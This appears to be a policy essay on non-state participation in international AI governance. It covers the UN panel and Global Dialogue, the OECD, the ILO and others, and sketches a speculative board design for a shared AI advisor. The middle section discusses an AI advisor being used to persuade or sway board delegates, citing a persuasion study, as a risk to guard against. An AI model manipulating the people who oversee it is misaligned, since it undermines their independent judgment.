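In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the rules for both and limits them to non-military uses of AI.

The panel's 40 members serve for three years "in their personal capacity" and write an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Secretary-General drew up the list of 40 after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports more than 2,600 candidates. The Secretary-General had to weigh expertise, region, gender and governments' nominations, and could pick no more than two people with the same nationality or affiliation. The rules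 exclude UN staff but not employees of AI companies, although every candidate has to disclose conflicts of interest.

A trade unionist could therefore join the panel, but only as an expert, and her union could neither instruct nor replace her. The panel's report must also be "non-prescriptive", so its members can describe a danger but can't tell governments what to do about it.

Only governments could vote on the appointments; NGOs had no vote. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and the list passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported having a panel but abstained, and expressed serious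 reservations about Russia's nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on the whole list, Ukraine could not vote against one member without voting against the other 39.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Dialogue is open to far more people than the panel, but it doesn't decide anything. Each year the president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, who choose the main topics and afterwards write a summary. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first Dialogue, and those of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will chair the second, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026).

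The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE, a project that supports civil society in digital policy, reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organisations, in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Just after the event the co-chairs had spoken of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). (The Global Network Initiative is an alliance of technology companies, NGOs, academics and investors.)

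Non-government participants needed accreditation, and nobody could attend purely as an individual, as CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* explains. The woman with the street cart would have had to find an accredited organisation willing to send her. She could instead have sent a written submission. The organisers received more than 1,500 submissions from organisations and individuals beforehand, according to IT-Online, a South African news site. Writing might also have been safer for the gay man with HIV, because the UN planned to stream the Dialogue and his government could have watched him speak.

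Speaking rights varied by session. The United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue* gave two and a half hours of the first day to government statements, which other participants could only "follow". It gave one hour to a plenary exchange in which industry, civil society and academia could also speak. Non-government participants had a better position in the four thematic discussions. CADE's *UN begins organising thematic leadership for AI governance summit* describes a plan for one government representative and one other participant to co-chair each discussion.

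The plan for the second day seems to have shifted towards governments. The draft set aside three hours that afternoon for joint plenaries and had no separate session for government statements. The programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* includes such a session and a 90-minute joint plenary.

*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) found that civil society sent the dialogue more written submissions than any other group. The effect of those submissions is much harder to determine. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions praised the event's co-chairs but found few opportunities to engage directly with governments, and thought women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented. At a follow-up meeting that also included companies and international organisations, participants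 complained that AI governance bodies did not show how outside comments shaped the results. The Global Network Initiative's report of that meeting calls for a move from "symbolic inclusion to actual agency".

The coalitions wanted the co-chairs' summary to call for bans or moratoria on some uses of AI, such as biometric mass surveillance. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the UN Innovation Network's abstract of the summary, lists human rights, especially the protection of children, among four areas of emerging agreement, but doesn't mention bans. Most governments would probably have supported protecting children anyway, so its inclusion is weak evidence of civil society's influence. Governments can also ignore the summary, which is only the co-chairs' account of the discussion.

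The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, comes closer to a decision. Its co-chairs must hold "intergovernmental consultations" to agree on priorities for international AI governance, and these priorities will feed into a UN review of digital policy. The co-chairs have to take account of contributions from others, but the consultations are between governments. Non-state groups can therefore speak at the conference but may be absent when governments agree on the priorities.

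### Consultation before negotiation

The UN's practice is typical. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) studied international work on AI up to mid-2025, using public documents, his own attendance at meetings and some interviews. He found that states decide whether to admit other groups and typically involve them at the consultation stage. States set the agenda, negotiate the commitments and control how they are carried out.

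One of his examples is the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights and democracy. NGOs, experts and companies took part in the preparatory work. The states then held the most sensitive negotiations behind closed doors, because the United States did not want their positions made public. The United States is only an observer at the Council of Europe, yet it could keep out NGOs from member countries.

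More than 2,000 delegates attended debates and other events at a 2023 summit on military AI in The Hague, but the Dutch government had prepared and negotiated the joint commitment before they arrived. The UN also separated discussion from negotiation when it drew up the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the panel and the Dialogue. Companies, NGOs and experts joined informal consultations on subjects including AI, and during the negotiations they received updates and could comment on drafts.

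The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, involved outsiders in drafting its 2019 recommendation on AI. The recommendation began as a paper by a group of experts nominated by governments and, to some extent, by industry, trade unions, civil society and academia. Government committees then revised and adopted the text. Helping to write the first draft probably gives outsiders more influence than speaking at a conference, because it can shape what everyone else argues about. But according to a government representative whom Natorski interviewed, the South Korean chair steered the talks towards something the United States would accept.

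The Global Partnership on AI began in 2020 with 14 states and the European Union, and grew to 29 members. It is now closely tied to the OECD. Natorski attributes its difficulties to the dominance of France and Canada, uncertain funding and an unclear mandate. When two governments dominate a body, even the other governments may have little influence, and adding NGOs would not have solved that.

Only governments signed the declarations of the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. Companies, academics and civil society attended by invitation. In Seoul in 2024, technology companies made a separate pledge. Civil society groups and others used the February 2026 summit in India to prepare comments for the UN Dialogue, according to the Global Network Initiative.

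Natorski's evidence mainly concerns formal authority. He leaves open how far companies, NGOs and experts influence governments indirectly. Companies have an obvious advantage because governments need their cooperation to control the systems those companies build. At a November 2026 AI safety summit in Barbados, the French president said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 "AI leaders" had signed a Paris Call for AI Security, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. If most of those leaders run companies, some firms now sign alongside governments without holding a formal seat in any governing body.

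UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Barbados that power was moving from states to a small number of companies and people. He asked member states to begin talks on a common framework for managing AI's risks. Civil society was due to attend the summit, but Goldberg noted beforehand, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, that nobody planned to negotiate rules there. If the framework talks begin, who may take part in them will matter more than who attended the summit.

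### What employers and workers negotiated at the ILO

In April 2026 the ILO held a five-day meeting on AI in manufacturing. Every interested government could send one representative, according to the ILO's invitation, *Technical meeting on challenges and opportunities for promoting decent work* (2026). The employers' and workers' groups on the ILO's Governing Body each chose eight representatives, without needing any government's approval. NGOs could attend as observers.

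Any member state could attend the ILO's meeting on AI in manufacturing, so governments could easily outnumber the 16 employer and worker representatives. Those representatives' influence probably depended more on the ILO's habit of deciding by consensus than on their numbers. Employers and workers could also send people who knew the subject. The workers' side brought union experts from eight countries, including India, Germany and the United States, according to IndustriALL's *ILO puts decent work at the centre of AI in manufacturing*. A Cypriot employers' federation sent a business development officer, who conveyed the views of Cypriot firms, according to Kiprinform's *Oev joins ILO technical committee on artificial intelligence in manufacturing*.

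The meeting adopted the ILO's first tripartite conclusions on the subject, according to Digital Watch's *ILO sets first global framework for AI use in manufacturing sector*. According to IndustriALL, they provide that employers must inform, involve and consult workers in good time when introducing AI systems likely to affect them. They also refer to training, privacy, social protection and sharing productivity gains. IndustriALL had proposed the meeting and was pleased with the result, so its summary may leave out what employers gained in return.

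The conclusions mainly ask the ILO's staff to collect data, do research, share examples of good practice and help governments, employers and unions. They are not a treaty, and a factory worker whose employer installs an AI camera without warning can't sue over them. The Governing Body was due to consider them in November 2026. A government can also weaken a negotiated text without winning a vote against it, by withholding money. The ILO has said it may have to cut staff after the United States withheld payments, according to Reuters' *UN labour agency chief Houngbo wins second term*, and this could limit even the modest programme in the conclusions.

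The June Conference's convention on platform work has more force because it is a treaty. It covers the use of algorithms to assign tasks and remove workers. Employers and workers voted on it, whereas observers were shut out of the hardest negotiations over the Council of Europe's treaty.

Delegates also argued about how the Conference's conclusions on gender equality should cover AI. Employers wanted to leave gender bias in AI to the talks on platform work, while the workers' group wanted the conclusions to mention it for work in general. According to IndustriALL's *Workers' rights advance at 2026 International Labour Conference* (2026), the workers kept their wording and secured a promise of an experts' meeting on AI and social dialogue, the ILO's term for negotiation and consultation among governments, employers and workers. This account comes from a union, but both successes are more specific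 than anything civil society could point to after the Dialogue in Geneva.

The ILO deals only with work, so its rules would not help an NGO worried about police use of AI.

| Body or process | Who chooses the participants | What non-state groups can do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | The Secretary-General proposes members and the General Assembly appoints them | Their people can serve as experts but not as representatives | Governments vote on appointments; the members write the report |
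| UN Global Dialogue | The General Assembly's president appoints the co-chairs; organisations need accreditation | Send comments, speak in some sessions and help chair thematic ones | Nobody votes; the co-chairs write the summary |
| OECD recommendation on AI | Governments and, to some extent, other groups nominated the experts | Helped to write the first draft | Governments |
| AI summits, 2023–25 | Host governments invited the others | Attended; companies made a separate pledge in Seoul | Governments signed the declarations |
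| Council of Europe treaty on AI | States | Took part in preparatory work | States |
| ILO meeting on AI in manufacturing | Governments, employers and workers each chose their own | Employers and workers negotiated; NGOs observed | The three groups adopted conclusions, which then went to the Governing Body |

### Proposals for a stronger say

The five coalitions at the Dialogue asked for more speaking roles, two weeks' notice of changes to panels, and a way for people who couldn't attend or get the floor to contribute. They also wanted help with visas, especially for people from the global South, since a right to speak in the hall doesn't help an activist who can't get into the host country. They did not ask for votes, and the Dialogue does not take any.

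Aneja and Gupta, of the research organisation Digital Futures Lab, want a larger change. They propose formal ways for evidence from civil society and affected communities to shape the Dialogue's priorities, findings and recommendations. Regular regional meetings would have their own resources and a mandate to influence the agenda. They do not propose votes for non-state groups, and neither they nor the coalitions discuss a shared AI advisor. Among the plans for joint control of AI, Forethought's would give votes only to countries, while Landemore's citizens' assembly would seat individuals instead of organisations.

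Many governments would resist giving non-state groups votes. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative treats countries as the only participants in international cooperation on AI, according to Natorski. The Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, joined China in insisting that states lead the work on the Global Digital Compact and that all states participate fully and equally. The United States objected even to a panel of scientists, partly on grounds of sovereignty.

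The developing countries' concern is reasonable. A small African state may have one overworked diplomat following AI, while a large NGO based in Washington or London has a whole team. If both had a vote, the state could lose influence it has only recently gained. Aneja and Gupta reply that power is also unequal within countries, so equality between governments does not ensure that poorer or persecuted citizens are heard. Both points can be true, so it would probably matter a good deal which non-state groups got the votes.

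A vote would also achieve little in a body without power. Aneja and Gupta accept that the Dialogue can't enforce anything, and consider the United States' absence from Geneva a serious weakness. A more modest reform would require the co-chairs to publish a reply to each main recommendation, much as PEPFAR told its country teams to record how they had considered civil society's views. Groups could then see whether anyone had taken up their comments, and no government would have to give up a vote.

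## How could non-state seats work on the board of an AI advisor?

Nobody has put non-state delegates on the board of a shared AI advisor, so any design for such seats is speculative. The design here uses rules from working institutions where they fit. Its seat numbers, deadlines and consent rule are invented, and no institution has tested them.

### Why an AI advisor is a harder case

In deciding who should have a say, the Global Fund's founders could start from three diseases, and the ILO's from workers and employers. An advisor that answers questions about medicine, farming, law and war would affect almost everyone, including people who never use it, so illness or occupation can't identify who should have a say in governing it. For example, if a grain trader can ask it about next year's harvest and a farmer can't, the farmer may sell too cheaply without knowing why.

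Some of the board's decisions will concern answers that are dangerous to disclose, such as a way to make a virus more contagious. A delegate can't describe such an answer to the people she represents, so she can't ask them how to vote on it.

Governments or the advisor's operators could also use the advisor to sway the board. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people and AI systems argue for positions on British policy in text conversations with members of the public. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

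The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight more hours studying how it argued.

A board could therefore cap the length of the advisor's briefings and forbid members to discuss a pending vote with it in private. Even then, the advisor would be about as persuasive as a well-coached champion debater. The AI systems in the experiments were instructed to persuade, so an advisor that only answered questions might influence people less. But a member government could ask it which arguments would win over a particular delegate, and an honest answer would help that government. The board could refuse such questions, give every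 member the same briefing, and have human staff write the case against each proposal. Training delegates would probably help too, because the AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue.

AI might also help a board notice who is missing. *The Empty Chair* (2025) describes a trial of a tool that raised absent viewpoints in a three-day assembly of 19 students discussing how their university should cut its carbon emissions. An advisor could do the same for patients or migrants. But migrants who aren't in the room can't correct the tool if it misdescribes them, and a board that hears a simulated migrant might feel less need to seat a real one.

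### Three ways to define a constituency

The board could give its non-state seats to occupational and interest groups, such as nurses, farmers or patients. Many of these groups already have international federations that could choose a delegate within months. But seven seats can't represent everyone the advisor affects, and the best-organised groups would be most likely to get them.

Another option is to divide the world outside the consortium into regions and give each a seat. This would directly help people whose state has not joined, but the regions would be very large. If 13 of the UN's 193 member states formed the consortium, 180 would remain outside, and seven regional delegates would each speak for people in about 26 countries. African governments already complain that one member of the Global Fund's board can't represent 22 or 24 countries.

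Randomly selected citizens would not need an organisation behind them. The first attempt to select citizens this way worldwide was the 2021 Global Assembly on the climate crisis. Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes how the assembly's organisers used NASA population data to pick 100 points around the world. A local organisation near each point recruited a pool of people by knocking on doors or approaching them in the street. The organisers then drew the final 100 people from these pools to match the world's population in age, gender, education and views on climate change.

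*Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, an evaluation by Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), shows how hard it was to assemble a representative citizens' panel. The 100 members came from 49 countries, with 18 each from China and India and none from the Pacific islands, which are among the places most exposed to climate change. Some local organisers recruited people they knew, and organisers in authoritarian countries found it hard to approach strangers about a political event. Members had varied backgrounds, but their discussions covered a narrower range of views than the public debate, possibly because the experts who briefed them had framed the subject narrowly. An AI advisor that wrote a panel's briefings could also narrow its discussions.

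A lottery also disadvantages small places. Taiwan, for example, has about 0.3% of the world's people. If organisers filled 100 seats by lottery in proportion to population, the chance that anyone from Taiwan would get one is about 26%. With seven seats, the chance is about 2%, while China and India together would get two or three seats on average.

Choosing a large panel by lot and having it instruct a delegate would therefore make more sense than choosing board members by lot. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes something similar for personal data, with randomly selected assemblies that would give or refuse consent on behalf of a wider population. Such assemblies usually have 30 to 200 members and can include people who aren't citizens of the place where they live. But they are slow. The Global Assembly met for 68 hours over 11 weeks, so a panel would have to settle principles in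 advance and leave its delegate to apply them to urgent decisions.

The table applies the three methods to the three invented people who might go unrepresented.

| | Occupation or interest | Region outside the membership | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor in Taipei | Represented only if doctors have a seat and their federation admits Taiwanese members | Represented, though she shares a delegate with many countries | About a one-in-four chance that a panel of 100 includes anyone from Taiwan |
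| Gay man with HIV in a hostile member state | Represented if patients or sexual minorities have a seat | Left out, because his state is a member | Someone like him might be on the panel but afraid to say so |
| Woman with a street cart | Left out unless informal workers have a seat | Left out, because her state is a member | She has the same chance as anyone else, if the recruiters reach her street |

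Combining several ways of filling the seats would leave out fewer people than any single method. Of seven seats, three might go to regions outside the membership, two to groups whose interests governments tend to neglect, such as patients and informal workers, and two to delegates instructed by a citizens' panel. This split is arbitrary, and each of the three regional delegates would cover about 60 countries.

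### Who would choose the delegates, and who would pay them?

Each constituency should choose its own delegates, without needing any member government's approval. International networks of patients and informal workers could hold elections among their affiliates. Universities, unions and professional bodies in the outside regions could register as voters, much as Indian NGOs did for their national committee. A credentials panel would have to keep government-run NGOs off the voter list. The citizens' panel could choose two of its own members or hire spokespeople who must follow its instructions.

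American trade policy takes the opposite approach. The *Labor Advisory Committee for Trade Negotiations and Trade Policy Charter* (2024), issued by the U.S. Department of Labor and the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative, sets up a committee of up to 30 union members to advise on trade deals, which the Trade Representative's office negotiates. The two agencies choose every member and pay them neither a fee nor travel costs. This is tolerable for a committee that only advises, but a government should not be able to replace delegates who can block its proposals.

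Unpaid seats favour organisations that can spare someone for a week. Companies advise the US Trade Representative through committees with similar terms, and the American Economic Liberties Project, a campaign group, found that business interests dominate the whole advisory system. Officials pick the members, so the lack of pay may be only part of the reason.

The Global Assembly paid its members so that they could take part. According to Democracy International's *Global Assembly*, 70 of the 100 members earned ten dollars a day or less. Participedia reports that several foundations and the Scottish government gave the project nearly $1 million, or about $10,000 per member. A permanent panel couldn't safely rely on such donors, who might lose interest or want a say in the agenda.

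The consortium could pay instead, provided it had no control over who received the money. It might set aside a fixed share of its budget for five years at a time, so that governments couldn't cut the delegates' funds after an unwelcome vote. European law already requires some companies to fund people who may oppose them. A European Works Council represents a multinational company's employees across several countries. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2450* (2025) requires management to cover the reasonable costs of members' training, and requires governments to make sure that a lack of money doesn't prevent a council from going to court.

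### Where would AI companies sit?

The Global Fund gives companies one voting seat and private foundations another, but neither the firm that built the advisor nor a rival firm should have a vote, because their conflicts of interest would be more direct. The firm that built the advisor would be voting on its own contract, who could inspect its system, and whether to publish evidence of faults. A rival would have reasons to vote the other way.

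The builder would still have to attend some meetings, because nobody else would know as much about how the system worked or what a proposed change might break. The board could require the builder to answer questions and then leave before the discussion. The board should also hear from the builder's engineers without their managers present, since they might describe a fault more frankly.

Companies could still gain influence by funding the groups that hold seats. The rules for American industry advisers offer a partial remedy. The *ITAC Operations Manual* (U.S. Department of Commerce and USTR, 2018) requires a nominee whose firm is more than 10% foreign-owned to show that the foreign owners don't control it, and requires consultants to disclose relevant clients. An AI board could adapt this by requiring delegates' organisations to publish any income from AI companies, and by barring those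 that get more than 10% of their income from such companies. Companies could easily evade this limit by giving through a friendly foundation, so the credentials panel would need the power to ask where a donor's own money came from.

### A board with 20 votes

Suppose the board has 20 members with one vote each, and a proposal needs the votes of two thirds of them, or at least 14. If six of the seats are non-state, the 14 state members can pass a proposal on their own. With a seventh non-state seat, the states would need at least one non-state vote, so the non-state members could block any proposal by voting together.

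| | 14 governments, 6 delegates | 13 governments, 7 delegates |
|---|---|---|
| All governments together | Can pass anything | One vote short |
| All delegates together | Need one government to block a proposal | Can block a proposal alone |
| Governments the delegates need to pass a proposal | 8 of 14 | 7 of 13 |
| Delegates' Shapley-Shubik index if governments vote separately | 40% | 50% |
| Delegates' index if governments vote as one | 0% | 50% |

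The indices assume that the delegates vote together. If seven delegates face 13 separate governments, their bloc can take any of 14 places in the order of joining. It is pivotal when at least seven governments are ahead of it, which happens in seven of the 14 places. If the governments also vote together, there are two blocs and neither can pass anything alone, so each has half the power.

If the member governments all agree, they can ignore six delegates. The delegates might still matter quite often, because governments rarely all agree. But they would be powerless when people outside the membership most need them, such as when the member governments all decide to keep a useful technology to themselves.

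The seventh seat helps only if the delegates vote together. If the 13 governments vote as one and the seven delegates vote separately, the governments need only one more vote, which they can get from whichever delegate asks for the least in return. The governments then have 87.5% of the power, and each delegate has less than 2%. A single government-run NGO among the seven would be enough to give the governments their fourteenth vote. Choosing the delegates in three different ways represents people better, but it also makes this weakness worse because those delegates would often disagree.

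Equal votes are also unrealistic. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52% of the votes, and it might refuse to join a board where it had one vote in 20.

### Consent on two reserved matters

The delegates could instead have a narrower power. Governments alone would decide ordinary matters, including the budget, the choice of company and the admission of new members. They would also need the consent of four of the seven delegates to cut off a population's access to the advisor or to withhold an answer that people need for their safety. Either decision can seriously harm people whom no government on the board represents.

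Imagine that a non-member country has access to the advisor, and its intelligence service uses the advisor to plan attacks on a member state's power grid. The board proposes to end all access from that country, including for 300 hospitals. Twelve of the 13 governments are in favour. Two of the seven non-state delegates agree with them, and the other five object that patients would suffer for something their government did.

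In a general vote of all 20 members, the proposal passes with 14 votes, even though most of the delegates object. Under the consent rule, the governments easily reach two thirds of their own group, which takes nine of the 13. But only two delegates consent, so the hospitals keep their access for now.

The governments would probably then offer something narrower, such as cutting off the ministries, the army and state-owned companies while letting the hospitals continue under closer monitoring. If two more delegates accept, it passes. The intelligence service could still try to use a hospital's account, and the member state whose grid was at risk might reasonably think that the delegates had accepted too much risk to its safety.

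For emergencies, the rules could let governments suspend access for 14 days without consent, with no second suspension on the same grounds. The 14-day limit is a guess at what would be long enough to stop an attack and short enough that a hospital can fall back on its old methods.

Warnings should follow a slightly different rule, going out after seven days unless four delegates agree to withhold them. Suppose the advisor estimates a 10% chance that a dam will fail in the next rainy season, and the government that owns the dam wants to keep the estimate quiet to avoid a panic. Other governments may go along with it because they will want the same favour one day. If the warning stayed secret until the board voted to release it, these governments could suppress it by never holding the vote.

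Instructions for making a weapon would not fall under this rule, because reading them wouldn't help anyone stay safe. A description of a flaw in hospital software, for example, is harder to classify, because it helps both the people who could fix the flaw and the people who could exploit it. Four delegates might sensibly agree to hold it back until the manufacturer had a repair ready.

The consent rule would protect only people who already had access. If the consortium had never connected Taiwan, there would be nothing to cut off, and the doctor in Taipei would gain only the right to a safety warning. The founders could extend the rule to every refusal of access, but delegates would then control the advisor's expansion as well as its withdrawal, which is a much larger power. A more limited improvement would be to make the board explain each refusal in writing and reconsider it every year.

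### Secrecy and cleared delegates

Delegates can't consent to withholding an answer unless they know what it is. The United States already shows secret papers to people outside government. Susan Schwab, a former US trade representative, told PolitiFact that well over 1,000 advisers with security clearances, including union leaders and environmental groups, take part in trade negotiations.

According to the industry advisers' manual, a new member goes through a background investigation that can take several months, receives a Secret-level clearance, and signs a non-disclosure agreement. Members may read classified papers only in government buildings. They may consult people outside the committee about less sensitive information, but only in general terms, for example by asking hypothetical questions. The duty of secrecy continues after they leave, and disclosing classified information can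 lead to prosecution.

An AI board could use similar rules. A delegate who had seen the warning about the dam could ask an engineer how dams of that type usually fail, as long as she didn't identify the dam. The answer might help her judge whether the advisor's estimate was plausible. The rules would still prevent her from asking the villagers downstream whether they would want to know about the warning.

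This kind of secrecy has hindered union advisers. In 2015, when the United States was negotiating the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a large trade agreement, members of the Labor Advisory Committee complained that officials showed them old American proposals instead of the current text (Labor Advisory Committee, 2015). Officials sometimes read passages aloud without letting them see the page. The most recent full labour proposal available to all cleared advisers was more than three years old. The members wrote a 16-page report for Congress, but officials let them publish only the first five pages, with changes and deletions. By then the Senate had already voted on the rules for approving the agreement.

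USTR's *A Note on Stakeholder Consultation* says that all advisers, whether from industry or elsewhere, have access to the same information. This doesn't answer the unions' complaint, because advisers could all be getting the same out-of-date text. One adviser wrote in Common Dreams (2015) that he had read the text given to advisers and raised strong objections with the president, but couldn't tell readers what they were. Thea Lee, a senior official of the union federation AFL-CIO, told International Business Times (2015) that a union adviser who disclosed details would face legal penalties and lose her clearance, which would weaken the union in later talks.

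A union member in that position can't tell a delegate who fought hard and lost from one who said nothing. The constituents of cleared delegates on an AI board would have the same problem, which is serious if the argument for seating those delegates is that their constituents can remove them.

Whoever decides what is secret can also make more things secret. Spiegelman (2025), in *Finance Committee lacks key information on trade talks, staffer says*, reported a Senate staffer's claim that USTR had classified even the list of countries it was negotiating with. On an AI board, governments that disliked the consent rule could try to classify the fact that an answer existed. Delegates would need a complete list of withheld answers, which could come from the advisor's records if an independent auditor checked them.

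The European Union's new rules for works councils put more limits on secrecy. When management shares something in confidence, it must give its reasons and, where possible, say how long the secrecy will last. It may withhold information only if sharing it would seriously harm the business, and employees' representatives can challenge either decision in court. They also have a right to tell the workforce about the non-confidential parts of the consultation and its outcome. These rules apply only from January 2029, so it is too early to say whether companies will give honest reasons.

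An AI board could combine the American clearances with the European limits. A joint panel, rather than any one government, would clear the delegates. Otherwise a member state could refuse clearance to a critic, or to a gay delegate it had convicted for his sexuality. Every secret would have a written reason and an expiry date. If the board voted to withhold an answer, it would announce this at once. It would publish the details, including each organisation's vote, after 90 days unless four delegates agreed to a longer delay.

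Constituents could then remove a delegate for a bad vote, though three months too late to change it. Some of the advisor's answers, such as the method for altering a virus, should never be made public. For these, a reviewer with security clearance could tell constituents whether their delegate had described her vote truthfully, but they would have to trust the reviewer.

### Deadlock, capture and states that refuse to join

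Governments might object that a board will get stuck if two groups of members must both agree. The planners of GCERF, a fund for preventing violent extremism, seem to have had a milder version of this worry. GCERF's framework suggested that when consensus failed, a decision should need a majority in each of two groups, one made up of donors and their allies and the other of recipient countries and NGOs. According to GCERF's *Governance Documents Part 1* (2015), its staff then proposed a simple majority of all voting members present, for simplicity.

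The consent rule reduces the risk of deadlock because it applies to only two subjects and, if nobody agrees, existing access continues and safety warnings go out. Governments can run everything else without the delegates. But delegates could still block one decision to win another, much as the ILO's employers did over the right to strike. For example, four delegates might refuse to cut off an obviously dangerous user until the board gave them more money. Having to publish their reasons would embarrass them but might not stop them.

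Capture is a more serious problem, because the delegates' votes would be worth buying or coercing. A consent rule helps somewhat, because united governments would need to win over four of the seven delegates, rather than the one they need under the general vote. If those four come from constituencies that choose their delegates in different ways, no single method will capture them all.

People on the citizens' panel would be hard to bribe before the draw, since nobody would know who they were, but their governments could threaten them afterwards. They should therefore vote by secret ballot. This would reduce their accountability only slightly because, like the members of the Global Assembly, they would represent only themselves. Delegates of organisations should vote openly so that the organisations' members can judge them. The rules on briefings are at least as important as the rules on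 elections, because none of these precautions would help against a slanted briefing from the advisor, which would reach all seven delegates at once.

Powerful states might also refuse to join. A government that could build its own advisor has little need to let patients and street vendors overrule it, and the United States objected even to a UN panel of scientists. Powerful states would give up less under a consent rule than under general voting seats, because a consent rule works with any division of votes among governments. The United States could keep its majority under Forethought's plan, as long as it needed the consent of four delegates to cut off a population or suppress a warning.

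Founders might even gain from the rule. A country whose users lost access to Anthropic's models has a reason to build its own system or buy a rival's. If it knew the consortium couldn't cut off its hospitals without the delegates' consent, it might be more willing to rely on the shared advisor. This is a guess about how governments would behave, and the rule would not reassure a country that cared mainly about its army.

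If the founders still refused, delegates could ask for a written, reasoned reply before a decision, as European Works Councils will be entitled to receive from management. Governments could still cut off the hospitals, but they would have to explain why to a delegate who had spoken for the patients. It may be better to accept this than to insist on a veto, because a balanced board would be no use to the doctor in Taipei if no state that could build an advisor had joined it. An advisor run by governments alone could still give her good medical answers.
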